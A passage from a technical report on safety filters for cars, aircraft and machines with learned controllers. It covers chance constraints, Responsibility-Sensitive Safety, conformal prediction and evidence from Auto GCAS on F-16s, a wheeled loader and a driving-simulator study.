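Controllers trained with UPSi also broke fewer limits during training and performed about as well as those trained without a filter. But a real drone cannot wait 10 seconds for each command. When UPSi finds no plan, it follows the rest of its last plan, and if that runs out, it passes on the task controller's command unfiltered.

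The certainty score measures how closely the networks' predictions match one another, not how accurate they are. Five networks trained on the same dry-road data may all predict the same wrong stopping distance in the rain.

### Allowing a small chance of failure

A *chance constraint* requires the system to stay within its limits with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Hsu and colleagues note that if *δ* = 0, the constraint is equivalent to the worst-case requirement, as long as the probability distribution covers the whole disturbance bound. If *δ* is greater than 0, the system may fail even if every assumption is true.

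*Stochastic reachability* calculates the highest probability with which any controller can meet such a requirement. Alessandro Abate, Maria Prandini, John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry set out a general version for discrete-time systems in 2008. For a constraint set *K* and a horizon of *N* steps, the calculation starts with *p*_N(*x*) = 1 inside *K* and works backwards:

*p*ₖ(*x*) = max over *u* of the expected value of *p*ₖ₊₁(next state), if *x* is in *K*, and 0 otherwise.

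This resembles the Isaacs equation, but it averages over the disturbances instead of taking the worst one.

Suppose the whole-number car's brakes fail 10 per cent of the time, independently at each step, and the car then keeps its speed. From speed 2, its best chance of never hitting the wall is:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying safe | 81% | 89.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 99.8% |

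With perfect brakes, a distance of 1 is enough. If the brakes may fail at every step, no distance is safe in the worst case, but an engineer who accepts a 1 per cent risk can use a distance of 5. Such a chance constraint is useful when safety can't be guaranteed in the worst case but the worst case is unlikely. It requires evidence of how often each disturbance occurs.

The period that the probability covers also matters. A risk of 0.1 per cent per step becomes about 63 per cent over 1,000 independent steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), which take 100 seconds at ten steps per second. To keep the total risk over that period to 0.1 per cent, the risk per step must be about one in a million.

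If failures at different steps are not independent, the total risk may be much lower. For example, if one car in 1,000 has faulty brakes that fail every time, the risk over 1,000 steps is still 0.1 per cent. Without knowing how failures are related, engineers can only add up the risks per step, which here gives an upper limit of 100 per cent.

### Other people as the worst-case disturbance

Drivers and pedestrians are part of the disturbance too, so engineers have to bound what they might do. Suppose a pedestrian just ahead of the car is 1 metre to the side of its path and could step out at 2 m/s, which gives the car half a second to stop. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it must not exceed 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h. With people along both kerbs, it would have to stay within that limit for the whole street.

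*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway with other vehicles on every side. Nothing the car does, even slowing to a crawl, can guarantee that none of them will hit it. It can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. The freezing robot problem is therefore partly a result of asking for a guarantee that no driver could give.

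### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose a weaker guarantee, that the car will never *cause* a collision. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care as five rules:

- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way.
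- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

RSS then turns these into formulas. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = max{ 0, *v*_r*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v*_r + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*) }.

Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to *a*, and then it brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes no harder than *B*. The first three terms sum to the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. When the front car is stationary, *ρ* = 0 and *b* = 1, the formula gives the braking parabola, *v*²/2.

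Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car may need 65.4 metres to stop and the front car 25, so the minimum gap is 40.4 metres. The table shows how this gap changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
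| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to brake at *b* or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the rear car will then never hit the front car, as long as the front car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this result and a similar one for cars driving towards each other in one lane.

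RSS is also quick to compute. On an ordinary road, the car can calculate a limit on its acceleration for each of its neighbours separately, then apply the strictest one.

### What reasonable behaviour leaves out

The guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than assumed. In the example above, if the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 2.8 metres sooner, and a rear car that reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as its rules allow hits it at about 4.7 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a higher *B* makes the model more realistic but the driving more defensive.

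IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that safety models for automated driving should consider, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions, so two companies can consider the same list and still keep very different distances from other vehicles. Some people want regulators to set the values.

A gap of 40 metres at 20 m/s is also about two seconds, which is long enough in dense traffic for other drivers to move into it, and the car has to drop back each time they do. A guarantee that the car will not be to blame for a collision may also do little to reassure its passengers, since another driver can still hit them. RSS guarantees that no collisions would occur if all road users followed its rules, but human drivers do not follow them.

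### Learning how far pedestrians stray from predictions

*Conformal prediction* uses data on people's past behaviour instead of assumptions about how they ought to behave. Suppose engineers have a program that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and 999 recorded walks that they did not use to train it. They run the program on every walk and take the 990th smallest error, say 0.8 metres. A circle of that radius around the next prediction contains the pedestrian with probability at least 99 per cent, however poor the program is, though a worse program gives a larger circle.

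With *n* recorded walks and an accepted risk *δ*, engineers rank the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up. They need at least 99 walks for a risk of 1 per cent and at least 999,999 for a risk of one in a million.

The method requires the new walk to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the walks is equally likely. Walks recorded outside an office may not be exchangeable with walks outside a school. The 99 per cent is also an average over pedestrians, so the circle could miss every running child if running children make up less than 1 per cent of pedestrians. To cover a whole path instead of a single moment, engineers can use the largest error along each walk.

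The car's own behaviour can also break the condition, because people react to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a simulator may predict accidents accurately for one driving program but not for another, because the new program might do something odd that confuses human drivers. Engineers who change the car's controller may therefore need new recordings.

### Acting on an uncertain state

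The filter also relies on measurements of the car's position and speed. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that a robot's sensors work at different rates, with different noise and delays. Suppose the car's distance reading may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres and its speed reading by up to 0.2 m/s. At a reading of 8 metres, the wall may be only 7.5 metres away. The car is then certain to be able to stop only if its speed reading is no more than about 3.7 m/s, instead of 4.

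Hsu and colleagues describe filters that keep a set of all the states the system might be in. A command must keep the system safe whichever of those states it is in, and there may be no such command even if each state is safe on its own. Suppose a robot is sliding down a corridor and is about to hit a side wall, but the set includes states near each wall. The robot could avoid the left wall by steering right or the right wall by steering left, but no single command works for both.

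An obstacle that the sensors miss entirely is harder to handle, because no margin around known obstacles covers it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing, so that at least two independent systems can detect every object. If each system has a 1 in 30,000 chance per hour of a dangerous miss, both will miss about once in a billion hours. Engineers can then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving rather than an impractical billion. But if fog or low sun affects both systems, their errors are not independent and the calculation does not hold.

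Sensors also cannot detect what is round a corner or behind a parked van. A cautious filter treats all unseen space as occupied and, as with the robot exploring a building without a map, keeps the car able to stop within the space known to be free. If fog limits the car's view to 8 metres, the filter limits its speed to 4 m/s.

That speed is safe only if whatever is hidden stays still. If someone just beyond the visible area may be walking towards the car at 1 m/s, the car's stopping distance plus the distance the person walks while it stops, *v*²/2 + *v*, must be at most 8 metres, which lowers the limit to about 3.1 m/s. Engineers again have to assume a top speed for people they cannot see, and if they assume a high one, the car must again slow to a crawl.

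### Computation that is wrong or late

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish *functional safety*, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs, from *nominal safety*, which concerns whether the decisions are safe when everything works. The theorems in earlier sections concern nominal safety. A filter with a sign error in its code could command acceleration towards the wall, even if the theorem holds for the correct version. Formal verification can rule out some of these errors.

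A correct answer can still come too late to keep the car safe. At 8 metres and 3.5 m/s, the car has a margin of 0.34 metres under the worst disturbance. If it coasts for the 0.2 seconds the filter takes to respond, it travels 0.7 metres and is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. The usual remedy is to check the state predicted for when the command takes effect, rather than the current state. If a check overruns, the machine can continue with its last verified plan.

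Some filters apply a command before the solver has finished improving it. Di Gregorio and colleagues' theorem also covers this case, because it can treat the solver as a fast part of the system. If the solver converges quickly enough compared with the robot's motion, and the filter keeps a margin, the unfinished commands are still safe. The researchers demonstrated this on a simulated six-joint arm that had to avoid four spherical obstacles.

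### Starting outside the safe set

If someone switches on the filter when the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, the car will crash. Engineers can prevent this by letting the task controller take over only from a state that passes the check. The RSS proof includes the same condition, since the car starts at rest and may not pull away until the gap ahead is safe.

Another driver can put the car outside its safe set after it has started. If a vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead at 20 m/s, the gap is 30 metres too short, though the car did not cause this. The original guarantee no longer applies, so the filter needs a separate rule for what to do next. The sideways gap was the last to become unsafe, so RSS first requires the other vehicle to stop moving across and the car not to move towards it. If the other driver keeps moving across, the car must brake, steer away or do both, provided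 it can find a manoeuvre that avoids a collision and restores a safe distance. It may assume that the other vehicle will keep accelerating or braking as it is now. The manoeuvre must not break the car's duties to anyone else, so the car may not swerve into a third vehicle.

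## Evidence from aircraft, vehicles and other machines

Engineers can prove that a safety filter works, but only experience with real machines shows whether the brakes, sensors and software behave as the proof assumes. Years of ordinary service provide the strongest evidence because nobody chose the situations in advance. Tests on full-size machines come next, then tests on laboratory models. Simulation is the weakest because it includes only situations its programmers thought of. The table lists the main examples in roughly that order, including three from earlier sections.

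| Machine | Who or what gives the commands | What can intervene | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter | human pilots | automatic recovery manoeuvre | in service since 2014 |
| X-62A research aircraft | learned controllers | safety pilot on board | flight tests |
| Wheeled loader | learned controllers | predictive filter | one work cycle |
| Electric car | professional driver | learned filter | marked course |
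| BMW 7-series | motion planners | verified fail-safe plan | staged driving tests |
| Miniature racing car | a person or a neural network | predictive filter | laboratory |
| Racing car | 83 volunteers | learned filter | driving simulator |
| Light aircraft | simulated and recorded flights | automatic recovery manoeuvre | simulation |

The only system here with a long service record protects human pilots, not learned controllers.

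### How an F-16 avoids the ground

US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Typically, the aircraft is working but the pilot has become disoriented, fixated on a target or passed out in a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

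The Air Force first tried warning pilots, but six different warning systems on the F-16 did not change its accident rate per flight hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and the systems often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and Lockheed Martin therefore developed the *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, or Auto GCAS, which can take control of the aircraft:

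1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the computer finds the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial sensors, scans the map ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. It continually predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll upright and pull up at 5 G, or five times the force of gravity.
4. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

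A fixed minimum altitude would not work as well, because the height an aircraft needs to pull out of a dive depends on its speed and angle. After subtracting gravity, a 5 G pull leaves about 4 G to curve the flight path upwards, so the path is roughly a circular arc of radius *v*²/4*g*, where *v* is the aircraft's speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft diving at angle *θ* loses about (*v*²/4*g*)(1 − cos *θ*) of height before it levels out. The table ignores the time needed to roll upright.

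| Dive angle | Height lost at 200 m/s | Height lost at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 35 m |
| 45° | 300 m | 670 m |
| 60° | 510 m | 1,150 m |

A fixed altitude limit high enough for recovery from the steepest dives would trigger the recovery manoeuvre constantly in low-level flight. The F-22 still uses a preset altitude because its programme office adopted the manoeuvre but not the terrain scanning.

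Auto GCAS simulates one manoeuvre and checks that it clears the ground, much as model predictive shielding checks a fallback. Because it checks one manoeuvre rather than computing a viability kernel, it may take over when a different manoeuvre could still work a little later. At 200 m/s in a 45-degree dive, for example, a 7 G pull would lose about 200 metres, compared with 300 for the simulated manoeuvre. The first pilot the system saved was conscious and pulled 7 G himself, so he recovered at a higher altitude than the autopilot would have alone.

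The developers still had to make the takeover late enough not to interfere with normal flying. They asked pilots to dive at the ground from many angles and found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. They set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too little for a pilot but enough for a computer.

### Flight tests and the rescue of May 2016

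Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that the test team completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, ending with a flight over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. DefenceTalk reported more than 2,000 recoveries. The Air Force began installing the system on its newer F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months.

The best-documented rescue took place over Arizona in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 G and more than 400 knots. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit said "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, and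 the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The student could not respond to the cockpit warnings or the instructor's orders, so this was the kind of accident that the older systems could not prevent.

### Counting saves

Published totals differ because they date from different times. AFRL credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Another AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The most recent dated count, at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, appeared on 2 December 2026 in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). It came from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who was announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system.

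The same total appears on an older page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, so it may not include the latest events. It still compares well with the Air Force's 2012 forecast that the system would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet.

Counting an event as a save assumes that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That assumption is fairly reliable here because the system waits until a pilot has almost no time to react. A list of saves also leaves out any crash the system failed to prevent, which is a bigger problem. Even if there were no such crashes, 12 successes out of 12 would rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The flight tests are stronger evidence about the failure rate, because 1,600 recoveries without a failure would rule out rates above about 0.2 per cent at the same confidence, if the tests were representative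 of real emergencies.

AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. The system relies on GPS and a stored terrain map, so it cannot help when these inputs are wrong. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes a fatal F-16 crash in Michigan in December 2020. The pilot lost GPS tracking, became disoriented in cloud at night and flew into a forest. The board blamed the disorientation and named the degraded GPS as a contributing factor. The report's summary does not mention Auto GCAS, so the crash is not evidence that the system failed. But it does show that a pilot may need rescue most when the aircraft's position data are unreliable.

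The system's coverage also has gaps. The software could not run on the analogue flight computers in older F-16s, so engineers had to develop new hardware for those aircraft. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, soon after installation began on the newer aircraft. The pilot can also override the system or switch it off.

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. AFRL has flown a combined system that chooses between several escape manoeuvres and coordinates them with the other aircraft. According to AFRL, the remaining obstacle was the lack of a data link fast and secure enough for operational use. The F-35 received ground-collision protection in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler.

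### Unnecessary takeovers in light aircraft

A ground collision avoidance system that works on a fighter may intervene far too often on another aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA version for light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated situations, it prevented 98.5 per cent of collisions.

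They then ran the system on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, totalling about 3,000 hours. It would have taken over unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of the flights, or almost once for every hour in the air.

Most of the problems occurred near airports, because a landing aircraft flies towards the ground on purpose. The system is supposed to stay inactive near runways, but it did not always do so. It also intervened during touch-and-go landings, where the pilot lands and immediately takes off again, and when pilots practised emergency landings. Hook and colleagues conclude that this version protects very well but needs more tuning.

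*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports better results for a fighter-style system that also uses barrier functions to keep the aircraft within its flight limits. The system avoided 99.88 per cent of collisions with no unnecessary activations. However, all the tests were simulated, and the light-aircraft study shows how much real flight data can add.

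### Landing and damaged aircraft

Auto GCAS assumes that the aircraft can still pull 5 G. An aircraft with a damaged wing might not be able to, so its computer would first have to estimate the aircraft's *flight envelope*, the set of speeds and manoeuvres that remain safe.

The maximum lift a wing can produce is proportional to the square of its speed. If damage cuts that lift by 20 per cent at every speed, the stall speed, which is the lowest speed at which the aircraft can stay level, rises by about 12 per cent (1/√0.8 ≈ 1.12), for example from 60 m/s to 67 m/s. An aircraft approaching the runway at 65 m/s, a safe speed before the damage, would now lose height however the pilot used the controls.

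*Viability Problems in Robotics* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) uses viability theory to compute a safe envelope for a landing aircraft and the control inputs that keep the aircraft inside it. It also describes field experiments in which a robot used the theory to reach a target in a town while avoiding obstacles. The aircraft result is a computation, but the robot experiments are evidence that the method can run on hardware.

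Damage is harder to handle than an ordinary landing because the aircraft's new flight envelope is unknown until the damage happens. The computer then has to estimate the new limits from a few minutes of flight data, and the most informative measurements are near the stall, which the aircraft should avoid.

### Learned controllers in a real fighter

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in 2023 they flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, said the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

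Pilots on board could switch off the learned controller, but according to DARPA they never needed to during the dogfights. The flights show that a learned controller can fly a full-size fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft. They are much weaker evidence for automatic filters, because the final safeguard was a trained person who could recognise trouble that no engineer had listed in advance.

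### A 23-tonne wheeled loader

A test on a construction machine comes closer to the combination this report examines, a learned controller with an automatic filter. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) automated a 23.2-tonne Caterpillar loader that bends in the middle to steer. It had only GPS, a motion sensor and a steering-angle sensor, so the computer could not detect which gear was engaged.

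One neural network proposes the loader's speed and steering angle four times a second, and another controls the engine and brakes to match the requested speed. Both networks learned in simulation and ran on the real loader without further training. Without a filter, the loader strayed up to 1.9 metres from its planned path.

The predictive filter checks each proposal with a simple model of how the loader responds. To allow for the model's errors, the team compared its predictions with recordings from the machine and widened every obstacle by the largest error they found. Each plan must end in a state from which the loader can stop before it reaches an obstacle. At a steady 2 m/s, the filter reserves about 3.3 metres for stopping, plus an allowance for the swing of the steering joint.

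The team compared three versions in simulation. The first changes only the next command, as the standard predictive filter does. The second keeps the whole sequence of commands close to the proposed sequence, and the third also steers the loader back to its intended path.

| What the filter tries to preserve | Closest approach to an obstacle | Average tracking error | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
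| Next command | 0.17 m | 1.65 m (first 27 s) | did not finish |
| All planned commands | 1.59 m | 3.60 m | 177 s |
| Commands and path | 1.08 m | 1.49 m | 137 s |

The first version chattered in front of the first obstacle and never got past it. All three versions kept the loader from hitting anything, so they differed mainly in whether the loader could do its job.

The team then ran the third version on the real loader for one production cycle. They deliberately placed the planned path 0.75 metres from a corridor wall. The loader is 3 metres wide, so following the path exactly would have driven its side into the wall. The filter kept that side about half a metre from the wall, then returned the loader to its path.

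This is good evidence that the method can correct a learned controller on a heavy machine, but one cycle is very little driving. The safety proof also holds only while the model's error stays within the margin, which the team took from past recordings. New commands came every 0.28 seconds on average instead of 0.25, and one gap lasted 0.59 seconds. The loader was slowly coming to a stop during that gap, but at 2 m/s it would have travelled 1.2 metres, and the filter's stopping distance allows for a delay of only 0.25 seconds.

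### Eighty-three drivers in a simulator

People may reject a filter that keeps them safe but interferes with their control. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 83 volunteers in a realistic racing simulator. The drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to race round Silverstone against a slower car.

The researchers compared two filters that used the same neural estimate of the safety value. The *last-resort* filter switched to its fallback at the edge of the estimated safe set, while the *human-centred* filter used a barrier condition to make smaller, earlier corrections. Arrows on the screen showed each correction.

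Each volunteer drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of the filters or none, then another five without help. There were 29 people in each filter group and 25 in the unassisted group. No one knew whether they would get help in the second session.

Drivers with the human-centred filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had fewer failures overall, but they did not have significantly fewer collisions. The researchers suggest that this was partly because they had not trained the filter against a hostile opponent, as doing so would have made overtaking impossible.

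The human-centred filter was not significantly safer than the last-resort one, but drivers felt more in control with it, found the ride smoother and were more satisfied. It intervened for 30 per cent of the session, compared with 20 per cent for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was about 40 per cent smaller.

The researchers warn that drivers could come to rely on the filter and fail to improve their skills. The experiment did not reproduce the forces or fear of a real crash, which could change how drivers respond when the car overrides their steering. Its evidence about learning is indirect because the filter was learned and the controller was human.

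### What aviation authorities accept

Commercial aviation requires no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and none of these experiments could demonstrate a rate that low. To show it from experience alone, at 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would need to fly about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Six hundred aircraft each flying 300 hours a year would take nearly 17,000 years. Manufacturers therefore have to rely mostly on analysis of the design, backed by tests of its parts.

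A filter could reduce what must be proved about a learned controller. Suppose the controller gives a fatal command once in 10,000 hours. If the filter misses only 1 in 100,000 of these commands, one gets through every billion hours. A filter that stops 98.5 per cent, the protection rate in the light-aircraft study, would still allow a crash about every 670,000 hours, which is 1,500 times too often. The same rate is very valuable on an F-16, where the filter backs up a pilot whom the Air Force already trusts to fly.

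ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to build such a filter for aircraft systems with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. A monitor and a trusted fallback limit what those functions can do. The light-aircraft system follows this design. Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. But following the standard does not guarantee approval, because the manufacturer still has to convince an aviation authority that the monitor and fallback are reliable enough.

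In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation. A controller with fixed weights is easier to assess because engineers can test the same version that will fly.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance the same year for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance did not yet cover systems that keep learning in service, or reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the controllers in this field. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Neither agency's published approach treats a runtime filter as a reason to skip assessing the learned component.

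### From human pilots to learned controllers

The service record of Auto GCAS is relevant to learned controllers because the recovery manoeuvre works the same way whether a pilot or a learned controller put the aircraft into the dive, provided the map, position and aircraft model are accurate. The record therefore supports the basic design, in which a simple system takes over from a more capable one only at the last moment.

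The F-16 record is much less informative about how often a filter would fail behind a learned controller. Pilots usually avoid the ground without help, so the system has been credited with only about a dozen rescues in 12 years across a fleet of hundreds. A learned controller that saves time by flying low might reach the edge of the safe set on every flight. If the recovery failed once in 1,000 attempts, the F-16 fleet might go decades without a failure, while a fleet that triggered it 1,000 times a day would average one failure a day.

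A learned controller may also be more likely than a pilot to fail at the same time as the filter. A pilot who loses consciousness does not usually cause the GPS to fail, but a learned controller may use the same GPS signal and terrain map as its filter. One bad input could then make the controller dive and prevent the filter from detecting the dive. In that case, the one-in-a-billion calculation above would be wrong, because it assumes that the controller and the filter fail independently.

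Unnecessary takeovers are also a different problem without a pilot. A pilot can cancel a mistaken pull-up on approach and land, but an uncrewed aircraft might climb away every time it tried to land, until it ran out of fuel.
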